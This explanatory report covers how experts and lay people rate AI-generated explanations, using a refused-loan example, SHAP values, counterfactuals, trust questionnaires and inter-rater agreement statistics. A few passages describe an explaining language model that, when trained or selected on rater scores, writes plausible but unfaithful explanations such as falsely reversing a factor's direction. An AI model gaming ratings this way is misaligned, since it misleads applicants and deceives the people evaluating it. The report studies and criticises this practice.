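# Rating machine explanations: expert and lay judgments of clarity, usefulness and trust, and how repeated feedback biases them

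## What is rated, who rates it, and how ratings feed back

A machine explanation is a software-generated account of why an AI system gave a particular output. Systems that score loans, read scans or sort job applications may contain millions of interacting numbers, and nobody can find a reason just by reading them. The field of explainable AI (XAI) therefore develops methods that put part of what the system did into readable form. Part of the demand for explanations is legal. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, cited in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026), entitles people subject to certain high-risk decisions, including credit scoring, to a "clear and meaningful explanation". The usual way to find out whether an explanation is clear or meaningful is to show it to people and ask them. Developers often use their answers, turned into scores,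 to decide which explanation to keep and how the next version should read.

### A refused loan, explained three ways

Suppose a bank uses a statistical model to estimate the chance that a borrower will default, and refuses every application with an estimate of 30% or more. An applicant who earns 28,000 a year asks for a 60-month loan. The model's estimate for her is 42%, compared with an average of 22% for all applicants, so the bank turns her down.

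The bank could send her a list of how much each feature, meaning each fact about her that the model uses, contributed to its output: income +9, length of the loan +8, existing debts +6, three credit cards −3. These are SHAP values, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They divide the gap between a model's average output and its output for one case into a signed amount for each feature. Each amount is the change in the model's expected output once that feature becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. Here the average output is 22, and hers is 22 + 9 + 8 + 6 − 3 = 42. She cannot infer from the +9 for income that a raise would take nine points off. SHAP builds on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players, and, as the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence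 Approaches* (2021) notes, a single value per feature cannot show how the output would change if the input changed.

A counterfactual explanation answers that question: "With 5,000 more income, we would have accepted you." If she earned 33,000 a year, for example, the model's estimate for her would drop to 29%. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed statements of this form to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time, without explaining the model's internal logic. Several counterfactuals can be true at once. If a 48-month loan would also have brought the estimate under 30%, the bank has to choose which one to send. She can ask for a shorter loan tomorrow, but she can't change her salary that quickly. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020)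 points out that the advice holds only if the bank still uses the same model when she comes back.

Or she could get a paragraph written by a language model:

> We could not approve your loan. Your income is low for the amount you asked for, 60 months is a long time to repay it, and you already have other debts. Your three credit cards counted slightly in your favour, but not enough to change the result.

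The credit scorer is the explained model, and the language model is the explaining model. In Van den Bulck and colleagues' set-up, the language model receives the applicant's details, comparison figures for accepted applicants, the predicted probability, the bank's threshold and the three largest SHAP values, along with instructions on content and style. It translates these into a written explanation. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) distinguishes this role from a more ambitious one, in which the language model gets no feature contributions and has to infer which features mattered. When a chat assistant explains its own answer, the same system is both the explaining and the explained model, and there is usually no list of contributions to check the explanation against.

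### Convincing and correct

In the list of contributions, the three credit cards lowered the applicant's estimated risk. If the paragraph instead said that they "counted slightly against you", it would be false but read just as well. Many readers would probably find it more natural, since three cards sound like a risk. An applicant who saw only that paragraph might cancel two of her cards before applying again, though nothing in the bank's model gives her a reason to.

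Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the standard names for the two properties that differ here. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model being explained reached its output. The credit card error is realistic. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, document a credit rationale in which a language model reversed the direction of three of the four factors in its prompt.

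Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that human judgment of an explanation's quality measures only plausibility. People who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. Checking whether an explanation improves people's decisions does not test faithfulness either, as they show with a made-up system that highlights parts of a text. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to accept answers with highlighted words and reject those with highlighted punctuation, so they do better at their task even though the highlights have no connection to how the system decided.

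The argument is persuasive for a rater who sees only the explanation. A data scientist who also had the SHAP list would catch the credit-card error in seconds, but she would be comparing two documents rather than rating one. The list also has limits. Pratama and Tseng describe such a list as "evidence about a model, not a transcript of it", so a paragraph can match the list even when the list describes the model poorly. No one can observe a language model's decision process directly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes how researchers instead use proxies for faithfulness, which rest on different assumptions and may give conflicting results.

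### What the question is about

Even with faithfulness set aside, "is this a good explanation?" can mean several things. The loan case separates them.

| Quality | In the loan case | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | The paragraph is well worded and well organised | Ask a reader |
| Understandability | The applicant feels able to follow it | Ask her |
| Tested understanding | She can work out what the model would do with a similar applicant | Set her the problem and mark the answer |
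| Usefulness | She judges that it helps her decide what to do next | Ask her |
| Trust | She states confidence in the model or in the explanation | Ask her |
| Reliance | A loan officer lets the refusal stand or overrides it | Watch what he does |

An editor who has never borrowed money can rate the clarity of a loan explanation, but its understandability has to be rated by the person who will use it. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) draws a similar distinction between goodness, which independent judges can assess out of context, and satisfaction, the degree to which users feel that they understand the system after working with it. Both differ from tested understanding, for which the paper suggests tasks such as predicting what the system will do next. The counterfactual about 5,000 more income is very clear, and the applicant may well feel that she follows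 it, but it gives her no basis for predicting whether someone with her income and no other debts would get the loan. The SHAP list is opaque to her but useful to the data scientist who maintains the model.

The names that studies give to these qualities don't reliably show what was measured. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) ignored the labels on other researchers' measures and classified them by the questions themselves, where these were available. They define reliance as a willingness to hand control to the machine, which is closer to an attitude than a behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, treat reliance as behaviour that an observer can record, and the word has that meaning here.

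On that reading, trust and reliance can occur separately. A loan officer who distrusts the model may still accept all its refusals because he is short of time, while another who trusts it may still check every case. When the model's output is a number, reliance can be measured by the weight of advice, which *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) describes as how far people move from their first estimate towards the machine's. If the officer first puts the applicant's risk at 20%, sees the model's 42% and settles on 31%, he has moved 11 of 22 points, a weight of 0.5. The weight doesn't measure whether he was right to move. Raees and Papangelis reserve the term appropriate reliance for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

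The applicant cannot overrule the bank, so her reliance shows in whether she contests the refusal and whether she changes her next application as the explanation suggests.

### Expertise in loans, in AI and in the system itself

Studies often use "expert" for a loan officer who knows lending, a data scientist who knows how models of this type work, or a clerk who has handled two thousand of this model's refusals. The clerk may have no training in lending or AI but has learned how this model tends to decide, for instance that long loans nearly always count heavily. In this report, an expert rater has training in the subject matter or in AI, and it always matters which. A lay rater, such as the applicant, has neither. Familiarity with the particular system is separate, and both expert and lay raters can have it.

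Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object to placing people on a single scale from novice to expert. They divide knowledge into formal (textbook theory), instrumental (practised use of tools) and personal (lived experience). Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject the data describe, or the wider social setting. This scheme recognises the applicant's knowledge of her own finances. She knows that the income of 28,000 in her file leaves out a second job, so she can see that an explanation faithful to the model still rests on a wrong figure. The loan officer and the data scientist cannot see the error because they are working from the file.

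These differences change what a person wants from an explanation. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, describe engineers who hand over a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have explained the model, while the decision-makers who receive it want to know how the prediction would change under some feasible intervention. If the bank's data scientist and loan officer had both rated the SHAP list for usefulness, a gap between their scores could reflect their jobs more than the list. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) therefore recommends that studies report participants' expertise in the domain, in AI and in data analysis separately. Studies also need to record familiarity with the system, because it changes over time. Suresh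 and colleagues note that people's needs may change with repeated exposure to a model, and a rater who scores its explanations every week gets that exposure.

### One round

Say the bank wants to improve its refusal letters. It recruits a panel, a group of raters who all score the same explanations. This one has ten lay raters who have applied for loans before. The first version of the paragraph uses the phrase "debt-to-income ratio". The bank asks, "How clear is this explanation?", with answers from 1 to 5, and the mean score is 3.1. The wording of the question and the number of options affect the result. The bank also invites comments, and three raters ask what a debt-to-income ratio is, while one finds the letter cold. A writer replaces the phrase with "your monthly debts take up almost half of your pay" and adds a sentence of sympathy. The panel rates the new version, and the mean rises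 to 3.8.

The bank completed one round, which consists of showing an explanation, collecting ratings or comments, and revising. The two means do not show whether the bank went back to the same ten people or recruited ten new ones, or whether it told them that they were reading an improved version. The writer made two changes at once, so the gain of 0.7 does not show which of them readers liked. If the paragraph had contained the false statement about the credit cards, the statement could easily have survived the revision, because it was clear and the bank asked about clarity.

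In a similar-looking practice, people inspect explanations and give feedback, once or over several cycles, and developers use the feedback to repair the explained model. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) survey this work in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*. At the bank, a loan officer might object that the length of the loan counts for far too much, and the developers might retrain the credit scorer. Later explanations could then earn better ratings because the bank was making more sensible decisions, even if the wording of its letters stayed the same.

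### Where the scores go

Reports of "iterative improvement with human feedback" cover three arrangements, and what separates them is the point at which human judgment enters.

At the bank, people's comments guided the revision, regardless of whether a human writer or a language model carried it out. Comments are informative because raters can point to the phrase that caused trouble. But commenting also gives raters a stake in the result if the same people rate again.

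A model can also revise alone, with people scoring the versions afterwards. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a component that could drive such a loop. A language model extracts the rank, sign and value that a paragraph gives for each feature, and the component compares these with the original SHAP table and reports any mismatch as an error. The credit-card slip is a wrong sign, one of the errors this check looks for. Because people score the versions only after all of them are finished, their scores evaluate the process without influencing it, and the bank could show the versions to a panel in shuffled order without saying which came first.

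In the remaining arrangement, the scores directly determine how explanations are written. The bank might have the language model write ten versions of each letter and keep the style that rates highest, or it might train the model directly to produce text that raters score well. Either process receives only a score, without the rater's reasons, and favours whatever raises it. If readers find it more natural that three credit cards should count against an applicant, a letter that falsely says they did can score higher than an accurate one. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue for a similar reason, because the incentives of the model and the human no longer match once plausibility becomes the model's goal. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train language models already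 favours explanations that sound right over faithful ones, before any bank starts collecting ratings.

The rise from 3.1 to 3.8 could therefore have several causes. The new paragraph may be better. The ten raters may have worked out the debt-to-income ratio when they read the first version, so they might now give that version 3.8 too. Or, if scores are used to select or train the explaining model, it may have learned to write what this panel likes, such as a sympathetic closing line, without helping anyone learn more about the refusal. More than one of these causes may be involved, and we can't tell which from the two means alone.

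## How questionnaires turn opinions into scores

The bank asked its panel a single question, "How clear is this explanation?", and averaged the answers. A questionnaire instead uses several statements on one theme, which researchers call items. Readers can misinterpret any single item. One might take "clear" to mean short, while another takes it to mean frank. If readers make different errors on different items, adding up the answers cancels out some of the error. Developers still need separate evidence that the total measures what the questionnaire is named for, and for questionnaires about AI explanations they have provided less of it than one might expect.

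### From answers to a total

Most of these questionnaires use Likert items, which are statements that a person rates by choosing one of several ordered responses, usually five, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Researchers number the responses 1 to 5 and add or average them. This treats the steps as equal, so moving from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" counts as much as moving from "neutral" to "agree". Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019) warn in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* that nothing justifies this assumption, although their own questionnaire relies on it.

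Some items are worded so that agreement indicates less of the quality being measured. *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024) gives an example from a questionnaire about general trust in machines. Answering 1 to "For the most part I distrust machines" shows a favourable attitude, while answering 1 to "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to" shows an unfavourable one. Researchers therefore reverse the first answer before adding up the scores, subtracting it from 6 on a five-point scale or from 8 on a seven-point scale.

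Reverse-worded items reduce how much people who agree with everything inflate the scores. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, wrote a 30-item questionnaire with seven responses per item, so totals run from 30 to 210. Ten of the items are negative and scored in reverse, so a 6 counts as a 2. Someone who ticks 6 for every item without reading gets 20 × 6 + 10 × 2 = 140, instead of the 180 that 30 positive items would have given. The drawback is that people misread reverse-worded items.

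The usual check on whether items belong together is Cronbach's alpha. Suppose four members of the bank's panel answer three items about the refusal letter:

| Rater | "The letter is clear" | "The letter is useful to me" | "I trust the letter" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Variance | 1.67 | 0.92 | 1.67 | 10.25 |

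The variance measures how widely the numbers in a column spread. For *k* items, alpha compares the spread of the totals with the spread of the separate items:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the totals)

Here the item variances add up to 4.25, and α = 3/2 × (1 − 4.25/10.25) = 0.88. If the answers to the three items were unrelated, the variance of the totals would also be about 4.25 instead of 10.25, and alpha would be close to zero. Alpha is high because people who liked the letter in one respect liked it in the others. Researchers usually look for 0.70 or more.

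### What a high alpha leaves open

An alpha of 0.88 does not establish that the three items, on clarity, usefulness and trust, measure one thing, because alpha depends only on the number of items and their average correlation. When the items have equal variances and an average correlation of *r*, the formula reduces to α = kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of items. For example, a questionnaire might have five items on clarity and five on trust, with a correlation of 0.7 between any two items in the same group and zero between items in different groups. The average correlation over all 45 pairs is 0.31, which gives a passing alpha of 0.82 even though the questionnaire measures two unrelated things.

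Alpha also doesn't show that the answers are about the explanation. Silva and colleagues gave 286 people multiple-choice questions with advice from a simulated robot. Seven groups each saw a different type of explanation with the advice, and an eighth saw none. Everyone then filled in the 30-item questionnaire, with statements such as "The explanations were useful." A later analysis by Silva and colleagues found three groups of items, with alphas between 0.81 and 0.83. But the people who saw no explanations still rated them 158 out of 210 on average. That was higher than the 145 from people who saw the robot's probability for each answer, and not far below the highest group average, 177, from people who saw counterfactuals.

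Those people may have been rating the robot's advice in general, or how well they felt they had done. Their answers were consistent across items, which is all that alpha measures. Readers of the bank's false sentence about the credit cards could likewise agree with every item and produce a high alpha.

### Questionnaires about the explanation

Hoffman and colleagues wrote separate questionnaires for goodness and satisfaction. Their Explanation Goodness Checklist is for researchers or subject-matter experts who did not build the system. They answer yes or no to seven statements: that the explanation helps the reader understand how the software works, is satisfying, is detailed enough, is complete enough, helps the reader use the software, and lets the reader know how accurate and how trustworthy it is. Hoffman and colleagues drew the statements from the research literature, and the validation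 study in the same paper covers only the satisfaction questionnaire.

*Development and validation of the TechTra Scales* (Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach) argues that yes-or-no answers are too coarse for comparing designs. The bank's first and second letters scored 3.1 and 3.8, but with yes-or-no answers both might have got seven ticks. *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction* (Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues) points out that researchers' own answers may only roughly approximate an explanation's quality. The wording adds to this difficulty, because an expert who agrees that an explanation "helps me understand" has not said whether it would help an applicant.

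The Explanation Satisfaction Scale is for people who have worked with the system. Its eight items, each with five response options, cover nearly the same ground as the checklist and add one on whether the explanation "is useful to my goals". In the first of two validation steps, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency, to judge whether each of nine draft items was essential, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. They used the votes to calculate a content validity ratio for each item, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when more than half of the judges endorse the item. The usual version counts only "essential" votes, but they also counted "useful" ones, which makes the test easier to pass. Even so, the average ratios for different professional groups ranged from 0.43 to 0.60, so at least one group fell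 below the 0.50 threshold they cite. They dropped the only reverse-worded item, on irrelevant details, because many of the judges found it confusing. Since all the remaining items are worded positively, someone who tends to agree with statements can give an explanation a high score without thinking.

In the second step, eight students and junior researchers rated good and deliberately bad explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone directions. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The first average is too high for eight items with five responses each, which can total at most 40, so perhaps the volunteers used the nine-item draft. Hoffman and colleagues also report an alpha of 0.86 and an average correlation between items of 0.71, but eight items correlating that strongly would normally give an alpha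 of about 0.95. These may be reporting errors, but the evidence is still limited to 35 specialists who thought the items relevant and eight people who rated good explanations above bad ones, and none of it comes from applicants reading about decisions that affected them.

Holzinger and colleagues intended their System Causability Scale for professionals, such as doctors, who use AI in their work. Causability is their term for how far an explanation gives its user a causal understanding. They modelled the ten items on the System Usability Scale, a 1986 questionnaire for judging software, and kept its five response options. Some items concern the explanations ("I found the explanations helped me to understand causality"), some concern the interface ("I could change the level of detail on demand"), and one concerns the completeness of the data. Each response is scored from 1 to 5 and the sum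 is divided by 50, so scores range from 0.2 to 1.

One doctor in Ottawa used the scale to rate a heart disease risk calculator, and the answers added up to 43 out of 50, or 0.86. Holzinger and colleagues present this as an illustration, and one doctor's rating can't show whether two doctors would agree or whether the ten items measure a single quality. There is reason for caution, because researchers had long assumed that the older usability scale measured only one quality, until factor analysis, described below, showed that it measured two.

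Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, produced an Italian version of the scale with the help of 15 experts and interviews with five students. The experts rejected the item on whether most people would quickly learn to understand the explanations. Of the nine remaining items, the one about understanding causality, which gives the scale its name, had the lowest content validity ratio. Attanasio and Mortezapour leave testing the Italian version's reliability to later studies.

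The most thoroughly tested of these questionnaires is the XEQ scale, short for XAI Experience Quality. Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024), in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, designed it for users who get several explanations in one session, for instance by asking a chatbot follow-up questions. It has 18 items with five responses, which they assigned to four dimensions:

- Learning, how far the experience builds knowledge: "The information presented during the experience was clear."
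- Utility, how far it helps with the task: "The experience helped me make more informed decisions."
- Fulfilment, how far it meets the user's goals for the explanation: "The experience was satisfying."
- Engagement, the quality of the interaction: "The experience progressed sensibly."

Thirteen XAI experts cut a list of 32 candidate items to these 18. Then 238 people, playing the role of a student or a welfare applicant, rated a session designed to be either good or poor. Alpha was 0.96. The average total was 71 out of 90 for the good sessions and 58 for the poor ones. When 35 of the participants answered again four weeks later, their two totals correlated at 0.76, so the scale gives fairly stable results when nothing has changed. A panel that rates letters repeatedly depends on this stability, and the older explanation questionnaires were published without evidence of it.

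Individual responses were harder to tell apart than group averages. Given one person's 18 answers, a statistical classifier correctly identified the kind of session that person had seen only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wijekoon and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two applications and did not compare XEQ with an established scale.

### Two wordings of trust

The trust questionnaires are older than the field of explainable AI. Madsen and Gregor published theirs in 2000 for users of software that gives advice on decisions. It has 25 items, five each on reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. They range from "The system performs reliably" to "I feel a sense of attachment to using the system." In their review, Hoffman and colleagues cite an alpha of 0.94 and a factor analysis that accounted for about 70% of the variance,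 but criticize the published reports for not explaining how to administer the questionnaire. They also note that its items do not refer explicitly to trust, and that some could equally measure how well a person understands the system.

Jian and colleagues, also in 2000, built a trust scale by collecting words that people associate with trust and distrust, grouping them by similarity and writing a statement for each group. It is one of the most widely used trust scales and normally has seven responses per item. Some statements are negative ("The system is deceptive", "I am wary of the system") and others positive ("The system is dependable", "I can trust the system"). The method shows what people mean by trust, but it can't show that someone's answers after reading one letter reflect how far that person trusts the system behind it. Hoffman and colleagues think that the first four statements,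 all about deception or suspicion, measure the same thing. Such overlap raises alpha without adding information.

Hoffman and colleagues assembled eight trust items for XAI from these and other sources. They call the resulting scale reliable because most of its items resemble those of scales with high reliability. That inference is weak, because alpha depends on how a particular group of people answers a particular set of items. Some of the items are also hard to answer. One combines two claims, that the tool is very reliable and that the user can depend on it to be right every time, so a loan officer who agrees with only the first cannot answer accurately.

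Adapting a scale can unintentionally change what it measures. One item from Jian and colleagues reads "I can trust the system." *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) replaces the system with the explanation throughout, so this item becomes "I can trust this explanation." The loan applicant whose file omits her second job may well trust the letter, which accurately reports that the model counted her income as low, but she has no reason to trust the system, which worked from the wrong income. She might answer 2 to the original wording and 6 to the adapted one, and a study could publish either score as "trust". Other items become hard to interpret, since it is unclear what it would mean for "the actions of the explanation" to have negative consequences.

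The satisfaction scale contains a third version, on whether the explanation "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the software. If a letter exposed a serious fault in the credit model, a careful reader could agree strongly with that item while trusting the model less. If the two kinds of item were averaged, her agreement would raise the system's score, even though it came from finding a fault.

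Such changes are common. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) rewords all eight satisfaction items to refer to "the trained model". *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) lists seven of the eight items, with seven response options instead of five, and credits them to a different framework. Neither change is necessarily harmful, but Hoffman and colleagues gathered their evidence on the original version.

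### Are clarity, usefulness and trust separate?

Factor analysis can test whether a questionnaire measures as many things as it has headings. It looks for a smaller number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that would account for the correlations between items. An item's loading is the strength of its link to a factor. In exploratory factor analysis, researchers use the data to estimate how many factors there are, and in confirmatory factor analysis, they specify in advance which items belong to which factor and check how well that fits the data. If people distinguish clarity from trust, the clarity items should load on one factor and the trust items on another, and the two factors should correlate only moderately.

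The clearest recent test on explanations produced poor results for the headings that group questionnaire items. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), 166 people compared two explanations of why software had marked a product review as genuine or fake: a written list of reasons and highlighted words in the review. Each person did this for six reviews, giving 996 sets of answers on six qualities. Two trust items covered increased trust in the system's decision and belief that the AI was right, and three understandability items covered ease, clarity and transparency. Alpha was acceptable for all six qualities, ranging from 0.71 to 0.88.

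Most of the factors, however, were nearly identical. Understandability correlated at 0.99 with satisfaction and at 0.97 with trust, and trust correlated at 0.96 with decision support (help with judging the review). Under the commonly used Fornell–Larcker criterion, a factor should have more in common with its own items than with any other factor. Its correlations with other factors should therefore not exceed the square root of the average share of variance it explains in its own items. For understandability, that share was 0.71, which gives a limit of 0.84. Understandability exceeded this limit with every quality except mental effort, the only one that was clearly distinct. The study attributes the overlap to a halo effect, in which one overall impression influences every answer, and treats differences between the qualities as provisional.

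Two features of the design probably increased the overlap. Participants were choosing between explanations, and most of them strongly preferred the written one, so a single preference could determine all their answers. The items on mental effort were also the only ones on which agreement counted against an explanation. Effort ratings may overlap less with the others because people judge effort separately or because they answer negative items differently, and the data can't distinguish between these possibilities.

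XEQ shows the same pattern in a milder form. Exploratory analysis of the answers from the 238 participants found one dominant factor. Wijekoon and colleagues argue that the four dimensions still underlie it, because every item loads above 0.5 on its own dimension. But high loadings show only that items belong to their dimension. Showing that the dimensions differ from each other requires the correlations between them, which the paper does not give. Eight of the loadings are also above 1, which suggests that they are unstandardised, in which case a cut-off of 0.5 has no fixed meaning. Until someone establishes that the dimensions are distinct, the total out of 90 is easier to defend than four separate scores.

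Questionnaires about trust in AI generally separate the components of trust somewhat better than questionnaires about a single explanation. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) finds two factors, cognitive trust with 18 items and affective, or emotional, trust with nine. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) tested an 11-item scale that has three parts in theory: benevolence, integrity and competence. Benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.97, so the study merged them and kept competence separate. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) reports four distinct factors. Affective trust correlated at 0.59 with benevolence and integrity, 0.56 with competence, and only 0.26 with perceived risk. People can evidently distinguish believing that a machine is competent from feeling warmly towards it. This may be easier for a familiar technology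 than for an explanation they have just read, though these studies did not test that comparison.

### One item per quality

Many studies use a single item instead of a scale. Hein and colleagues describe a common practice of writing one item for the study at hand, often without testing it. Alpha cannot be computed for a single item, and one misunderstood word affects the whole score. Silva and colleagues moved their single-item results to an appendix for this reason. But a single item is quick to answer, and people who rate a letter every week will tire of 18 statements sooner than of one. "How clear is this letter?" may be good enough for an average over a large panel, but it is much less suitable for showing that clarity rose while trust did not.

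A single item can also miss that a quality is best in moderation. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) collected one rating for each of several qualities across 30 scenarios. Most scales ran from 1 to 6, but complexity ran from −2 (too simple) to +2 (too complex), and complexity ratings clustered around 0 when satisfaction was highest. On an ordinary agree-or-disagree item about whether the explanation was simple, the simplest version would have scored best.

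*XplainLLM* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) generated explanations of how language models had answered common-sense questions, and used one questionnaire item to measure each quality. Three experts in language processing and 50 crowd workers rated 20 of the explanations on seven criteria adapted from Hoffman and colleagues, answering disagree, neutral or agree to each item. On a scale from 0 to 1, the crowd workers' averages ran from 0.80 for satisfaction to 0.89 for understandability, and the experts' from 0.89 to 0.98. The language model GPT-3.5 rated the same explanations 0.98 on all seven criteria.

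Among the crowd workers, ratings of trustworthiness correlated with ratings of understandability at 0.71 and with ratings of accuracy at 0.68. Trustworthiness and understandability therefore share about half of their variance (0.71² ≈ 0.50). The two could still differ, but by less than this suggests, because random error in single items weakens the correlation between them. If each item had a reliability of 0.8, which would be generous for three responses, the correlation without the error would be 0.71/0.8, or about 0.89.

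Chen and colleagues take the correlation to suggest that clearer explanations increase trust. It could also mean that raters formed one overall impression and scored every criterion to match it. Or some explanations may have been both unclear and wrong, which would produce a correlation even if raters judged each criterion separately. When the model had answered correctly, its explanations scored 0.91 for understandability and 0.87 for accuracy; when it had answered wrongly, they scored 0.74 and 0.64.

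To find out whether raters judge accuracy and clarity separately, the bank has to change one quality and keep the others the same. It could give everyone on the panel the SHAP list, then send half of them the letter with the correct sentence about the credit cards and the other half an equally well-written letter with the false one. If the group that received the false sentence gave lower ratings for accuracy but the same ratings for clarity, the raters would be judging the two separately. If clarity ratings fell as well, the bank could no longer treat its clarity score as a judgment of the writing.

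## How far raters agree, and how to correct for severe and lenient ones

One member of the bank's panel may give a letter 5 for clarity while another gives it 3. They may have noticed different things, or the second person may rarely score anything above 3. The panel's average is the same either way, so researchers report how far raters agree. Some also estimate each rater's severity, a stable tendency to score lower or higher than others on the same material.

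### Krippendorff's alpha

Suppose three members of the panel score four versions of the refusal letter for clarity, from 1 to 5:

| Rater | Letter 1 | Letter 2 | Letter 3 | Letter 4 | Rater's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Carla | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Letter's mean | 4 | 3 | 2.67 | 2.33 | 3 |

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement about each letter with the spread of scores in the whole table:

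α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, derives the version of alpha for scores treated as evenly spaced numbers. The observed disagreement, Dₒ, is the average squared difference between two scores of the same letter. The scores for Letter 1 differ by 2, 1 and 1, so the squares are 4, 1 and 1. Across all four letters, the squares for the 12 pairs add up to 28, so Dₒ = 28/12 = 2.333. The expected disagreement, Dₑ, is the average squared difference between any two of the twelve scores, regardless of letter. The squares for these 66 pairs add up to 168, so Dₑ = 168/66 = 2.545. Alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ = 1 − 2.333/2.545 = 0.08.

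An alpha of 1 means that the raters agreed on the score for every letter. At 0, two scores of the same letter differ as much, on average, as two scores picked at random from the whole table, and below 0 they differ more. By a common convention, researchers rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.80, so by that standard the bank should discard these scores.

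But Ana and Ben put the letters in exactly the same order. Ben just scores everything two points lower. For the two of them alone, Dₒ is 4, Dₑ is 3.43 and alpha is −0.17. Ana and Carla disagree about which letter is worst, yet their alpha is higher, at 0.13, because their scores lie closer together. Krippendorff's alpha measures absolute agreement, and a rater who is consistently strict lowers it as surely as one who answers at random. Agreement in ranking needs a different measure, such as a correlation, which is 1 for Ana and Ben and 0.5 for Ana and Carla. (Cronbach's alpha, which shares only the name, would also be 1 if the bank treated Ana and Ben as two items of a questionnaire.)

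The kind of agreement the bank needs depends on what it uses the scores to decide. If it sends out only letters that score 4 or more, Ana would approve three of these and Ben none, so absolute agreement is essential. If the same people score every version and the bank keeps the best one, agreement in ranking is enough.

Any such coefficient from a small table is also imprecise. In Hughes's example with twelve units and four raters, alpha is 0.74, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 1.00. Leaving out one unit raises alpha to 0.86.

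### Seven experts and a greenhouse

Low agreement between raters is a practical problem in *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026), a study of industrial control. The paper describes a method that identifies which limit and which forecast led a predictive controller to act, and has a language model write the explanation. For example, a controller may turn on a greenhouse's heating at 05:30, while the air is still warm enough, because the forecast implies that the temperature would otherwise fall below its limit by 10:30. The paper tests the method on a greenhouse, a building's heating and cooling, and a chemical plant.

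Four control engineers, a mathematician and two psychologists rated the explanations. The paper calls all seven experts, but by the definition used here the psychologists are expert raters only if they also have training in control or AI, and the paper does not mention any. Each person was supposed to judge 26 scenarios on five-point scales, which would have produced 182 sets of ratings. The paper reports 155 and does not explain the difference.

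| Quality | Mean out of 5 | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 3.43 | 0.26 |
| Accuracy | 3.29 | 0.12 |
| Trust | 3.21 | 0.14 |
| Usefulness | 3.08 | not reported |

The alphas cover only the greenhouse scenarios the raters had in common. Naagarajan and colleagues call 0.26 "moderate" in one place and low in another. They also say the clarity mean of 3.43 shows "strong consensus", but a mean can't show consensus, because 3.43 can come from seven raters who all give 3 or 4 or from a panel split between 5s and 2s.

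They defend the ratings on several grounds. One is that raters can be expected to disagree, since theorists value mathematical rigour while practitioners want something they can act on. As precedent they cite *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2018), which they say found alphas from −0.08 to 0.31 among expert groups judging medical AI explanations. The preprint of that survey is a literature review and contains no such figures, though it does support the weaker claim that different groups of users need different explanations.

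Naagarajan and colleagues could have tested their account by calculating alpha for the four engineers alone. If the engineers agreed with each other much better than with the psychologists, differing priorities would be a plausible cause. Differing priorities would explain disagreement about usefulness better than disagreement about accuracy. People can reasonably differ over what is useful to them, but accuracy here meant technical correctness, and whether the forecast caused the heating to come on is a matter of fact. Yet accuracy has the lowest alpha of the three qualities.

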